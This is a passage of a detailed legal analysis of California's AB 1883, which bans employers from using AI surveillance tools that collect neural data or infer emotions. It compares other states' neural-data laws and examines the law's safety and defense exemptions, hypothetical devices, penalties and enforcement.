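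Scores that combine data from several sensors are harder to classify. The program behind the Berkeley earbuds used eye movements as well as brain signals, and another maker might add a pulse sensor. Such a score is partly inferred from nonneural information, and the definition sets no minimum for the neural share. A court would have good reason to hold that one nonneural input doesn't exempt the whole score, since any manufacturer could otherwise avoid the law by adding a cheap sensor. But that reading relies more on the law's purpose than on its wording.

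### How other states define it

Like California, most states that have acted defined neural data and then extended existing privacy protections to it, as the briefing note *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) explained to Vermont lawmakers. The definitions differ considerably. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, ranked California's as generally the broadest of the four then enacted.

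The wording and dates below for Colorado, Montana and Connecticut come from a comparison chart by Spivack and Victory (2025) in *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*. Those for Vermont's privacy act, S.71, come from *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) by the law firm Cooley.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 24-1058 | Central and peripheral data that a device can process | Data that nobody uses or intends to use for identification | Law since August 2024 |
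| Montana SB 163 | Central and peripheral data, including data captured by neurotechnology | Physical effects such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate | Law since October 2025 |
| Connecticut SB 1295 | Central data | Peripheral data | Law, mostly effective July 2026 |
| Vermont S.71 | Central data | Peripheral data | Enacted, effective January 2028 |
| Vermont H.814 | A general right to neural data privacy | A definition and any penalty | Law since May 2026 |
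| Virginia HB 654 | Central and peripheral data, as a type of biometric data | Data that nobody uses to identify a specific person | Failed in February 2026 |

Colorado's law places neural data inside a larger category, "biological data", which covers only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification. A company that estimates a customer's mood from EEG isn't trying to identify the customer. Victory doubted that the law would reach many consumer uses of neural data, if any, because companies don't currently use such data for identification. Senator Becker, who proposed California's law, told the Assembly committee he feared that databases of brain scans might one day be used to identify people against their will. California's definition covers neural data whether or not anyone uses it for identification.

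The first version of SB 1223 also borrowed from Colorado by covering nervous system data that "neurotechnology" could process. It defined neurotechnology as devices that connect with the nervous system. The committee found this somewhat circular and objected that the meaning of neural data would shift from year to year as devices improved. Lawmakers removed the term "neurotechnology", so the present definition doesn't mention any kind of device.

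Montana's statute lists exclusions that in California appear only in a committee analysis. That makes heart rate and eye tracking easier to classify in Montana, but not EMG, because "motor activity" is on the excluded list and it is unclear from the statute whether the phrase includes the electrical signal in a muscle. The bigger gap may be in who has to comply, because Montana added neural data to a genetic privacy law whose duties fall on organizations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyze genetic data. A headband maker that never handles genetic data might have no duties to its customers under that law, a result Victory thought lawmakers may not have intended.

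Connecticut covers only data from the central nervous system, which avoids the argument about wristbands. Its definition includes signals from an EEG headband and almost certainly excludes those from an EMG wristband. This is close to what TechNet's coalition wanted in California. But it leaves out peripheral signals, which can also show how someone reacts to what they see or hear. Victory also questioned whether anyone can fully separate data from the central and peripheral nervous systems, because the two are so closely linked. Connecticut has no express exclusion for inferences from nonneural information, but it has less need for one than California because its definition covers far fewer signals.

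Vermont passed two measures within about a month of each other in 2026. H.814 was originally the more ambitious. It covered both central and peripheral data and required written consent before anyone recorded such data through a brain-computer interface, according to an earlier survey of that year's bills by Cooley (2026). The version that passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognizes a right to "mental and neural data privacy" but does not define neural data. It directs an advisory council to propose definitions by January 15, 2027. S.71 contains the enforceable rules and uses Connecticut's narrower definition. The council could therefore recommend a different definition almost a year before S.71 takes effect.

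Virginia's bill would have had the same weakness as Colorado's law, because it listed neural data alongside fingerprints and voiceprints as data that could identify a specific individual. A subcommittee set the bill aside on February 4, and BillTrack50's *VA HB654* (2026) records that it was still in committee on February 18 and died with the session.

Two New York budget bills from 2026 copied California's wording almost word for word in proposed rules for data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with.

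### Whether to define by source or by inference

All these definitions start from the nervous system, and Victory questioned whether they should. A company can combine heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech to estimate how someone feels. Victory argued that this estimate is functionally no different from one based on nerve signals, and may reveal more. A law that protects only nerve signals also encourages the belief that brain data is unique, when browsing history can offer similar clues about what someone is thinking.

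Research on drowsy drivers supports the objection. Programs can detect drowsiness from EEG or from the vehicle's movements, so a supervisor could learn much the same thing from either, but only the EEG result would be neural data in California.

Data that the neural definition excludes may still qualify as "biometric information" under other parts of the CCPA, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. However, biometric information counts as sensitive only when a business processes it to identify a particular person. A stress score from a smartwatch would be more likely to qualify as health information.

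Lawmakers could instead regulate what companies infer or what they do with the inference. Victory urged lawmakers to specify which uses or outcomes concern them. Some state proposals from early 2026 move in that direction by counting information derived from behavior as neural data, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026).

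Delaware has enacted a broader rule about inferences. Its HB 380, signed on September 2, 2026, takes effect on the same day as AB 1883. It adds neural data to the state's list of sensitive data and protects inferences from other data when someone has "used [them] to reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). If a company inferred from a customer's typing that the customer was being treated for depression, that inference would be sensitive even though the keystrokes were not.

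This approach is only as broad as its list of categories. A medical diagnosis is on Delaware's list, but a guess that someone is bored or distracted probably wouldn't qualify. The law also does little about monitoring at work because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting as employees (Future of Privacy Forum, *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, 2026). However, new duties apply to reports that third parties use for employment decisions.

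The main argument for a source-based rule is that it is easier to apply. Perseus Strategies (2024) wrote in a press release supporting SB 1223 that neural data "can only be gathered through the use of neurotechnologies". An inspector can therefore start by checking whether a device has sensors that record the nervous system. To enforce a rule about inferences, the inspector has to find out what information the software derives from the data, and the vendor can change that with an update.

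Rules about inferences can also reach further than lawmakers intend. Industry groups say that Delaware's wording could cover routine analytics and online shopping data, according to *Delaware HB 380*, by the compliance company Captain Compliance. An early version of California's AB 1883 would have banned tools that infer whether workers are engaging in legally protected activity, and the state's local governments feared that courts might apply the ban to ordinary security cameras and ID badges.

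State Senator Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, gave The Colorado Sun (2025) a different reason to protect the data itself: "what can you read from it five years from now", she asked, given how fast the technology is advancing. Better software might later extract more from a recording that shows only drowsiness today. A rule about inferences would apply only when somebody drew the new conclusion, and the company might have held the recording for years by then.

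Kipp's point strongly supports having a source-based rule, but not relying on it alone. Such a rule works well for EEG and poorly for EMG, where even the source is open to argument, and it doesn't cover a fatigue score calculated from steering. California already partly combines the two approaches. AB 1883 separately bans AI tools that infer emotions, whichever sensor they use. As Victory noted, the CCPA's extra protections for sensitive information apply only when a business collects or uses it to infer characteristics about a person. A headset that only turns brain signals into cursor movements therefore collects neural data without necessarily triggering those protections. They would apply if the company used the same recording to estimate the wearer's mood.

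## Deciding whether an employer may use a neural sensor

Some employers will still be able to collect neural data legally after AB 1883 takes effect. The rules are in sections 1580, 1581 and 1583 of the Labor Code, which GovBuddy reproduces in their final form. They amount to six questions:

1. Is the organization an employer?
2. Is the person wearing the device, or otherwise under observation, an employee?
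3. Is the device a workplace surveillance tool?
4. Does it use AI?
5. Does the employer use it to collect neural data or to infer emotions?
6. Does an exception apply?

AB 1883 bans the use only if the answers to questions 1 to 5 are all yes and the answer to question 6 is no. Questions 5 and 6 are the hardest to answer. The law isn't in force yet, so the answers below come from its wording and history, not from rulings.

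### Employers and employees

An employer is any person or governmental entity, of any size, that employs someone or controls anyone's wages, hours or working conditions, even through somebody else. The text names all branches of state government, the University of California, cities, counties, and school and transit districts. The CCPA, by contrast, covers only for-profit companies that meet certain thresholds. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy gave this wider reach as a reason to support the bill, according to the committee analysis in CalMatters' bill history.

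Both sides of a staffing arrangement count as employers. If a warehouse gets its forklift drivers from a labor contractor, neither company can avoid the ban by having the other monitor them with headbands. A company that only makes or sells headbands has no duties under AB 1883 toward its customers' employees who wear them.

An employee is "a person employed by an employer", and to employ people means to "engage, suffer, or permit" them to work. The bill covered independent contractors until August 13, but the final text doesn't. The Labor Code generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise, so calling someone a contractor in a contract isn't enough to make them one. A truck driver who owns the truck could be either an employee or a contractor.

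The Senate labor committee's analysis mentions HireVue software that scores job applicants on their tone of voice and choice of words in video interviews. Even if such a score amounts to an inference about emotion, AB 1883 doesn't apply to an employer who uses it only before hiring, because applicants are not yet employees.

### Surveillance tools and AI

The definition of a surveillance tool covers almost any device that collects data about employees "by means other than direct observation by a person". A supervisor watching a driver yawn is therefore not using one. Public employers complained that the definition includes ID badges and Slack. The employer's motive is irrelevant, so a wristband that replaces a computer mouse qualifies, as does a headband that tracks alertness.

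The tool must also use AI, which AB 1883 defines as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A program trained on labeled recordings to detect tiredness clearly fits. A device that sounds an alarm whenever slow brain waves pass a level an engineer set is a harder case, because it arguably follows a rule without inferring anything.

AB 1883's ban doesn't cover neural sensors that use no AI. It wouldn't stop an employer from recording employees' EEG with an ordinary recorder and paying a technician to read the traces, though few would do this. Before July 2, the bill banned employers from collecting neural data with any surveillance tool, so the Senate's amendments created this gap.

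An employer might argue that the ban applies only when AI itself collects the data. In a headband, the electrodes collect the signals and AI only interprets them. The digest, a summary by the Legislature's lawyers at the top of the bill, gives this argument some support because it describes a tool "that uses artificial intelligence to, among other things, collect neural data". But sensors always collect the signals, so this reading would leave the ban on neural data with almost nothing to cover. A court would more likely ask whether the tool includes AI and whether the employer uses the tool to collect neural data. Buying the recorder and the software separately probably wouldn't avoid the ban either, because the definition of a surveillance tool includes "any system".

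### Collecting neural data or inferring emotions

An employer violates the ban if it collects neural data, whatever it hopes to learn from it, or if it infers emotions from any kind of sensor or data.

AB 1883 doesn't define "emotional state". Anger and sadness obviously qualify, but stress, boredom and concentration are debatable. The original bill defined emotion recognition technology as AI that analyzes a worker's biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, vocal intonation or heart rate. Lawmakers deleted that definition in April, so the ban isn't limited to bodily signals and could apply to software that guesses an employee's mood from emails.

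Tiredness is probably not an emotional state. Most people would call it a physical condition. The European Union's AI Act already bans emotional monitoring at work, HR Dive notes, but its introductory recitals treat fatigue as a physical condition, not an emotion, and give systems that monitor pilots and drivers as an example. A California court wouldn't have to follow European law but would have little reason to disagree. So a camera that watches a driver's eyelids for signs of sleep would probably fall outside California's ban, because it neither collects neural data nor infers an emotion.

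HR Dive quotes a University of Michigan researcher who called AI's ability to measure emotions "controversial and contested". An employer can't use those doubts as a defense, because an inference about someone's feelings can be illegal even if it's wrong.

The ban applies only if the employer uses the tool for one of the banned activities. Until August 21, it applied to AI tools "capable of" those activities, so a company could have broken the law by issuing headsets with a brain-sensing feature that it never switched on. The final text replaces "capable of" with "for". That should protect the company, but the Senate's floor analysis didn't single out the change, and the Assembly's last analysis still described the ban in terms of what tools are capable of. A cautious employer would keep a record showing that the feature was off.

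### Why consent doesn't help

These sections make no exception for consent. An employer can't make a prohibited headband legal by having employees sign a form, and the text doesn't let a union consent for them. California's Civil Code also provides that a private agreement can't override a law "established for a public reason".

The argument for leaving consent out is that people who need a job may not feel free to refuse. The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis with the point that people shouldn't have to trade their privacy for the chance to work.

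The limits apply even when employees consent, and there is no exception for research. A neurotechnology company could therefore break the law by testing AI-equipped prototypes on staff who volunteered. Recruiting testers from outside the company would be safer. Employees can still buy their own earbuds and keep the readings to themselves, because then the employer isn't using the earbuds or the readings.

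### The safety clause

Section 1581(b) is the least clear sentence in the law and the most important one for fatigue monitoring. It states that the section "does not prohibit" employers from using surveillance tools "to ensure safety" and then adds, after a comma, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications in subdivision (a)". Those specifications are the two banned activities, inferring emotions and collecting neural data.

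On a broad reading, an employer may use any tool to ensure safety, even one that collects neural data, and only tools for other purposes must avoid the banned activities. LAist described the bill this way in August, reporting that employers couldn't collect brain data "unless that data is used for safety". On a narrow reading, safety tools must avoid the banned activities too. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) wrote that a tool used for safety or anything else has to fall outside "the prohibited specifications". A fatigue headband that uses AI would be legal on the broad reading and illegal on the narrow one.

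The grammar favors the broad reading. The sentence has a comma after "safety" but none between "otherwise" and "if", so the condition most naturally applies only to "otherwise". A drafter who wanted it to cover safety too could have written "to ensure safety or otherwise, if". California courts generally apply a condition to the words just before it unless the punctuation or context supports a different reading. But the sentence is clumsy enough that the comma may be a mistake.

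Courts also try to give every part of a law some effect. On the narrow reading, the words "to ensure safety" would have no effect, because the clause would permit any tool that the ban doesn't cover. Section 1583 also uses the phrase "does not prohibit", and there it plainly creates an exemption for some federal work.

The earlier versions of the bill are harder to interpret. The clause first appeared on April 13, with a limit. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, employers could use tools to ensure safety as long as the tools did not use AI to make inferences about emotions, gait and several other matters. The bill's text listed neural data among them. A headband that used AI to calculate fatigue from brain waves would therefore have been illegal under that version, even as a safety device. On July 2 the Senate deleted the limit and added the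 present ending, "or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications".

Deleting an express limit usually suggests that lawmakers no longer wanted it. The July 2 digest supports that conclusion because it listed use "to ensure safety" among the bill's exemptions.

But the Senate had another reason to rewrite the limit, which mentioned gait, protected status and protected activity. The same amendments removed all three from the ban, so the new ending may just be a shorter way to keep what was left. The Senate committees' analyses from June 29 and July 1 describe the planned amendments without mentioning a new safety exception, which would have been a large concession to employers. On August 13 the digest stopped describing safety as an exemption, although the clause stayed the same. The Legislature's lawyers may have changed their minds, or they may merely have been editing a sentence that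 had combined the safety clause with the federal exemption.

The consequences of the broad reading also count against it. The exception would cover emotions as well as neural data, so an employer could scan employees' faces for anger and justify it as violence prevention. It would be odd for lawmakers to put a strict condition on defense contractors in section 1583 while giving every employer an unconditional safety exception. California courts also usually interpret worker-protection laws generously and exceptions to them narrowly.

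The broad reading is somewhat stronger, because the narrow one makes the mention of safety pointless and restores a limit that the Senate struck out. But the question is close, and an employer who puts AI headbands on drivers in January will be taking a legal risk.

Even on the broad reading, the employer must be using the tool "to ensure safety". AB 1883 doesn't define that phrase or require evidence that a device works, so one that produces mostly false alarms might still qualify. But a court could hold that an untested device doesn't "ensure" safety.

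The law is harder to apply when an employer has mixed motives. Suppose a company monitors fatigue to prevent crashes but also uses the scores to decide bonuses. The second use is probably prohibited, because the exception covers using the tool for safety, not for setting pay, and the rest of the clause doesn't permit other uses of a tool that collects neural data. But the company could reply that it collected the data lawfully and that AB 1883 regulates the use of tools, not of the data they have already produced. The law has no separate rules on who may see safety data, how long an employer may keep it or what else the employer may do with it, so it offers only uncertain protection against the spread of monitoring from safety into management that Kies predicts.

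### The exemption for aircraft and defense work

Section 1583 exempts employers developing aircraft for the national airspace, or products and services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. The exemption applies only if a federal statute, regulation or binding contract covers the operation and using the tool is "reasonably necessary" to comply with it. It lifts both the ban on inferring emotions and the ban on collecting neural data.

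Suppose an Air Force contract requires a company to measure how tired test pilots become in a new cockpit. EEG headbands for those pilots would probably qualify for the exemption. Headbands for the company's accountants wouldn't, since the contract doesn't concern their fatigue. If the contract merely permitted EEG and the company could easily meet the terms without it, the exemption probably wouldn't cover the pilots' headbands either.

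The word "development" limits the exemption further. An airline operates aircraft but doesn't develop them. Trucking companies must follow federal rules on drivers' hours, but those rules concern neither aircraft nor defense, so they can't exempt a fatigue headband under section 1583.

Contractors help shape their own contracts, which may create a loophole. A company could propose brain monitoring in its bid, then cite the signed contract as the reason it needs the headbands. The text doesn't address whether an employer can rely on a necessity it created itself.

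### Five cases

The table assumes the employer is a private company in California with no relevant federal contract. All five devices are workplace surveillance tools and are assumed to use AI.

| Device | Banned activity | Possible exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue headband for truck drivers | Collects neural data | Safety clause | Disputed; somewhat more likely legal if used only for safety |
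| Earbuds that schedule office breaks | Collect neural data | None | Illegal |
| Wristband that only controls a computer | May collect neural data | None | Unclear |
| Headset that lets an employee with ALS communicate | Collects neural data, on a literal reading | None | Unclear, but a court would probably try to allow it |
| Software that scores emotion in call center voices | Infers emotions | None | Illegal if it scores employees |

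**The fatigue headband** meets every condition of the ban because it records EEG and uses AI to judge alertness, so an employer may use it only if the safety clause applies. A company that relies on the clause should use the readings as narrowly as it can. Waking a drowsy driver or ordering a rest stop is plainly about safety. Changing a roster so that fewer people drive at 4 a.m. probably is too. Dismissing the driver who sets off the most alarms is much harder to defend, even though the company could say it was removing a danger from the road.

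A trucking company can avoid the dispute by choosing a different sensor. Cameras that watch the driver's eyes and software that tracks the truck's movement can both detect drowsiness without collecting neural data. Oakland Privacy similarly argued to lawmakers that other methods could work as well as biometric tools. That may be too optimistic, since cameras and steering sensors have weaknesses too. But a company with a workable alternative gains little by using a headband that might violate the law.

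**The earbuds** are the clearest case of illegal neural monitoring. CalMatters reported that brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people are likely to be productive and when they should take a break. For an office employer, those predictions serve productivity or comfort, not safety. Dell's experiment with break schedules would probably be illegal if the company repeated it on employees in California from January, even if they volunteered. Giving managers only team averages wouldn't help, because the earbuds would still have to collect each person's signals.

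The answer could change with the job. Breaks for crane operators might be a safety measure, which would raise the dispute over section 1581(b) again. The answer is also less clear if an employer hands out earbuds as a wellness benefit and only the wearer sees the results. AB 1883 doesn't state whether supplying a tool that collects neural data, without receiving any of the data, counts as using the tool "on employees".

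Assuming that the electrical signals from muscles count as neural data, a company that issues wristbands in place of computer mice could argue that it uses them "for" controlling computers, not collecting neural data. But a trucking company could make the same argument about headbands meant to prevent crashes. If only the employer's final aim mattered, the ban would cover almost nothing, because hardly anyone collects neural data for its own sake.

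It makes more sense to ask whether the employer obtains the signals. If the wristband converts them into clicks and immediately discards them, the company receives about as much information as it would from a mouse. If the wristband sends recordings to the company's server, the company has collected neural data. AB 1883 doesn't make this distinction. It doesn't define "collecting" or adopt the CCPA's definition, which includes gathering, receiving or accessing information by any means.

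The phrase "on employees" also helps the company a little, because it suggests something an employer does to its staff, whereas an employee who controls a computer with a wristband is using the device herself. That argument is weaker if the company requires everyone to wear one.

**The ALS headset** is harder to defend on the wording alone, because it records EEG, the clearest kind of neural data. The employer can argue that it isn't using a surveillance tool if the employee owns the headset, but a literal reading of AB 1883 could make it illegal for the employer to buy one. The bill has no exception for medical devices or disability accommodations, and the employee's wish to use the headset counts only as consent. By contrast, the European ban on inferring emotions at work has express exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

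The literal reading leads to strange results. If a fatigue score calculated from EEG is neural data, then a message decoded from EEG may be neural data too. An employer with AI in its email system might then collect neural data each time an employee sent such a message through Outlook. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the message as an ordinary communication that the employee chose to send.

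Disability law gives a court another reason to allow the headset. State and federal law require employers to make reasonable accommodations for employees with disabilities, and courts try to read laws so that they don't conflict. Lawmakers also showed no sign of wanting to stop someone with ALS from working. But the law has no explicit exemption for assistive devices, which leaves the question unsettled, so the employer would still be wise to leave the brain recordings with the employee or the device maker and receive only the messages.

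**The voice software** records sound, not neural data, but it can still break the ban on inferring emotions. Verint's call center system is the kind of product Bryan had in mind. A vendor might argue that its software scores tone, not feelings, since a worker can sound cheerful while miserable. That defense would be weak if the software labels a voice "happy" or "frustrated", and stronger if it measures only how fast people talk or how often they interrupt.

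Burger King's "Patty" assistant is probably legal. According to HR Dive, it works through employees' headsets and can identify phrases they use that are associated with friendliness. Saying "thank you" reveals very little about how a person feels. Burger King has described Patty as a coaching tool that isn't meant to track individual employees, but AB 1883 has no exception for coaching, so that description wouldn't protect the company if the software did infer emotions.

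The text is less clear about software that scores the customer's mood. The ban applies only to tools that an employer uses "on employees", but it covers inferences about "an individual's emotional state", which on a literal reading includes a customer's. Software that records both sides of a call and rates only the customer might therefore be illegal. The original bill referred to "a worker's" emotional state, and the committee analyses do not explain why the wording changed in April. Since the law is about employees, a court might well limit the ban to their emotions. Until one does, a call center that wants to score customers' moods would be safer with software that analyzes only the customer's side of the call.

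## Enforcing the workplace ban

From January, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce AB 1883, but neither has to. Employees can report violations, but the Legislature removed their right to sue from the bill 17 days before the final vote. The rules are in section 1582 of the Labor Code.

Suppose a trucking company makes 50 drivers each wear AI fatigue headbands for 250 shifts a year, and a court would find that the safety clause doesn't protect the company.

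### From a complaint to a penalty

A case could start with a worker's complaint or with an investigation that the Labor Commissioner opens independently. AB 1883 has no complaint procedure of its own. It relies on four other sections of the Labor Code, which mostly deal with unpaid wages and retaliation, according to a March committee analysis in CalMatters' bill history. One gives workers a year to file a retaliation complaint, but it is unclear whether that deadline would apply to a complaint about brain monitoring.

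During the investigation, the commissioner can order temporary relief to "mitigate a violation or maintain the status quo". For example, the commissioner could tell the company to stop using the headbands or to keep its recordings as evidence. If the commissioner finds a violation, the commissioner may issue a citation, a formal notice that imposes a penalty. The company can contest the citation at a hearing and then in court.

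The commissioner can also sue the company in any county where the violation allegedly happened or where the company does business. A public prosecutor can also sue, without waiting for the commissioner. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1331, the bill on bathroom surveillance, defines public prosecutors as the Attorney General, district attorneys, city attorneys, county counsels and other city or county prosecutors.

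In such a lawsuit, the official can ask the court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, such as an order to stop using the headbands while the case continues. The official can also seek attorney's fees and costs, but Section 1582 does not give the company a right to recover its fees if it wins.

The section also lists punitive damages as a kind of injunctive relief, which they are not. This mistake makes it harder to predict when a court would award them. California law generally protects public employers from punitive damages.

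Section 1582 doesn't require an employer to delete neural data that it collected illegally. An official who wanted the drivers' recordings erased would have to persuade a court to order it.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. It can be a statutory penalty, which goes to the employee, or a civil penalty, which generally goes to the state, "but not both, for the same violation". If an employee receives $500 for a violation, a district attorney can't collect another $500 for the state for the same violation. This rule doesn't prevent a court from also granting an injunction or attorney's fees.

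### Counting violations

AB 1883 doesn't define what counts as one violation, and for the trucking company, the definition could change the maximum penalty from $500 to millions of dollars.

| What counts as one violation | Number in a year | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole headband program | 1 | $500 |
| Each driver | 50 | $25,000 |
| Each driver in each two-week pay period | 1,300 | $650,000 |
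| Each shift a driver works | 12,500 | $6.25 million |

Barnes & Thornburg warned employers that penalties could add up quickly if officials count violations "per employee, per use, or per incident". The amounts in the table are maximums, and an official or a court could impose a smaller penalty.

Employers could cite the bill's history to argue for a low count of violations. When Bryan introduced the bill, the penalty was up to $500 "per employee for each violation". The April 13 amendments deleted "per employee", which suggests that lawmakers no longer wanted to multiply the penalty by the number of employees. The ban also refers to using a tool "on employees", in the plural, so a company could argue that one program is one violation.

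The rule against double penalties refers to a penalty "paid to the employee", in the singular. If the whole program were one violation, 50 drivers would have to share $500, and section 1582 includes no method for dividing it. A $500 maximum would hardly deter a company that could afford 50 headbands. The most natural minimum therefore seems to be one violation per driver.

The argument for counting each shift as a separate violation is that the company uses the headband again every time a driver starts work. Lawmakers specified a unit in the minimum-wage section, from which AB 1883 takes its citation procedure, by setting penalties for each underpaid employee in each pay period. AB 1883 has no such wording, so an official could reasonably argue for counting shifts and an employer for counting drivers.

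Illinois had a similar dispute over its biometric privacy law. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that workers at the restaurant chain White Castle had a new claim each time the company scanned their fingerprints. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois lawmakers changed the law the next year so that each person could generally recover only once. A California court might be wary of a similar result, especially since both the state and federal constitutions forbid excessive fines.

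The count also affects whether a case is worth bringing. The Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500, so a three-day trial would cost the courts more than the $25,000 maximum penalty for 50 drivers. The penalty alone probably wouldn't justify the case, but an injunction could.

### Whether officials will act

Until August 21, the bill required the Labor Commissioner to enforce the ban. The final text replaces "shall" with "may", so the commissioner can prioritize other cases. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had noted that the commissioner mainly enforces wage laws and protects workers from related retaliation, and that regulating surveillance tools is generally outside that work.

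The Senate committee estimated that enforcement would cost $2.5 million a year, but it made that estimate when the commissioner still had a duty to act. AB 1883 doesn't provide that money, and the commissioner would need to collect 5,000 maximum penalties a year to match it.

Public prosecutors may not provide the missing enforcement. The Assembly committee concluded that the state Justice Department, which the Attorney General heads, was unlikely to sue employers under the bill. It based this on the department's own estimate. City and county lawyers can also sue, and they can choose their own cases. But a county counsel also represents the county and would be unlikely to sue it for monitoring its own employees.

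Prosecutors may also have only two years to enforce the ban under AB 1883. The bill lets them do so through a chapter of the Labor Code that authorizes such cases only until January 1, 2029. Unless lawmakers extend that date, the Labor Commissioner may be the only official who can enforce the ban afterward.

### How employees lost the right to sue

For six months, the bill included a right for workers to sue for damages "caused by the violation". The union that bargained for them as their exclusive representative could also have sued, which would have helped employees who were afraid to sue in their own names.

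The Senate Appropriations Committee removed the private right of action on August 13. The committee's analysis lists the change as one of the bill author's own amendments, as does *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*, a page by the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. The labor law blog OnLabor mistakenly described a private right of action even after the Legislature had passed the bill, and GovBuddy's summary still does.

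The confusion is understandable because the final text still provides that "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor may recover a penalty". An employee could argue that a right to recover a penalty must include a right to sue for it, because there would otherwise be little reason to list employees beside two officials who can sue.

That argument is weak. Section 1582 describes civil actions only by the commissioner and public prosecutors, and the Assembly's last analysis listed the private right of action among the provisions the Senate deleted. On August 21 lawmakers also removed a reference to section 98, under which employees can seek unpaid wages and penalties at a hearing before the commissioner. California courts look for clear evidence that lawmakers wanted to create a private right to sue, and the evidence here suggests they did not.

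The words are probably left over from the earlier version. A court can give them some effect by reading them to mean that an employee may receive the penalty when an official wins the case.

### The Private Attorneys General Act

The Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) may give employees a better way to sue. It lets an employee seek civil penalties on behalf of the state and other employees when an employer violates the Labor Code. The employee must first notify the state, which can investigate the claim itself.

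California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) generally lets employees pursue penalties that state labor officials could have collected, even under sections that give employees no right to sue directly. AB 1883 seems to qualify, because its ban is in the Labor Code and the Labor Commissioner can impose a civil penalty for breaking it. One of the 50 drivers could therefore argue that removing the private right of action from AB 1883 did not rule out a PAGA claim.

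Lawmakers could have ruled out PAGA claims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August analysis described PAGA just before the committee struck the private right of action, but the amendments don't mention it. The Legislature has limited PAGA in other laws. For example, under SB 400, a 2025 law, certain payments that employers make to correct underpaid wages don't by themselves create a PAGA claim, according to JD Supra's *California’s 2024-2025 Legislative Session Closes with a Host of New Employment Laws*.

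The employee has the stronger argument, though no court has decided the question. PAGA exists to supplement public enforcement, and a court may hesitate to create an exception that lawmakers didn't write. An employer would answer that allowing PAGA claims would in effect restore the private suits that lawmakers removed. The employer would probably be right that the amendment was meant to leave enforcement to public officials.

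Even a successful PAGA case might bring the drivers little money. Under 2024 reforms, employees generally receive 35% of the penalties and the state receives the rest. If a court counted one violation per driver and awarded the maximum, the drivers would share $8,750, or $175 each. Their lawyers could recover fees separately, so a law firm might still take the case.

Employees may also have claims that don't depend on AB 1883. California's constitution protects privacy, and courts let people sue private companies as well as the government for violating that right. But an employee would have to show a serious invasion of privacy, and proving that the employer used a banned tool wouldn't be enough by itself.

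### The case for each kind of enforcement

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that private suits would expose companies of any size to penalties for "any misstep" in interpreting the bill. Fresno County warned that public agencies would face lawsuits under a law that was "vague, sweeping, and littered with unintended consequences". Much of that criticism concerned earlier, broader versions of the bill. The Assembly's last analysis still quoted the county's objections to private suits and per-employee penalties, although lawmakers had removed both provisions.

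The argument still has some force against the final text. A company might read the safety clause carefully and wrongly conclude that fatigue headbands are legal. A public official could be satisfied if the company stopped using them, while a private lawyer working for a share of the award would have more reason to demand money. Public enforcement also makes it easier to apply one interpretation across the state, although prosecutors in different counties could still disagree.

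Yet the same business coalition complained that enforcement by the Labor Commissioner would require more staff and money. Private suits would reduce that burden. Their main advantage is that employees could act even if officials were too busy or uninterested. Recovering attorney's fees would make small claims practical, and the threat of a suit might deter companies that expected officials to ignore violations.

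The August 13 amendment removed private suits from the bill. Limiting the suits would have addressed some of the employers' concerns. Lawmakers could, for instance, have let companies correct a first violation without penalty or capped the amount each employee could recover. The California Federation of Labor Unions still declared victory when Newsom signed the bill without private suits.

AB 1883 allows local ordinances that give employees equal or greater protection. A city or county might try to restore some of what employees lost by letting them sue under its own ban. Business groups had asked lawmakers to block such ordinances so that companies would face one set of rules.

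### How a violation would come to light

AB 1883 doesn't require employers to tell employees which tools they use, report those tools to the state or submit to audits. Officials will therefore depend heavily on complaints, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that many workers who know their employer monitors them don't know how much it collects or what it does with the data.

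A driver will notice a headband but may not realize that an earbud that plays music is also a brain sensor. Even a driver who knows that a device records EEG may not know whether its software uses AI. Emotion recognition can be completely hidden. For example, a call center that already records its calls could run the recordings through new software without changing anything that employees see or hear.

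An employee who suspects a violation may be afraid to report it. AB 1883 does not itself prohibit retaliation, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations to the government. Unions may notice a new device when several members complain about it. Advertising can also help reveal violations, since vendors sometimes name their customers or describe what they say their software can detect.

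Other bills would have given investigators more information about workplace surveillance. AB 1898, which failed, would have required employers to tell workers in writing at least 90 days before introducing certain AI tools, including those used for surveillance. SB 238 would require employers to tell the Department of Industrial Relations each year which surveillance tools they use, what information the tools collect and who can see it. SB 238 was still in an Assembly committee in late June.

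A register wouldn't by itself reveal that a company had left a banned tool off its list, but officials could compare what employers report with what vendors sell, and employees could check whether a new headset was listed. CalPrivacy's separate rules will require some businesses to assess the privacy risks of their systems, but those rules don't cover every employer that AB 1883 does.

Discovering a violation late can also reduce the penalty. California generally allows one year to sue for a penalty, unless a law sets a different deadline. If the trucking company kept its program secret for three years, officials might be able to seek penalties only for the most recent year.

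### Possible legal challenges

The federal government could challenge the ban. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal AB 1883, so the department would have to convince a judge that the ban conflicts with federal law or the US Constitution. Congress could also pass a law that overrides state rules on AI.

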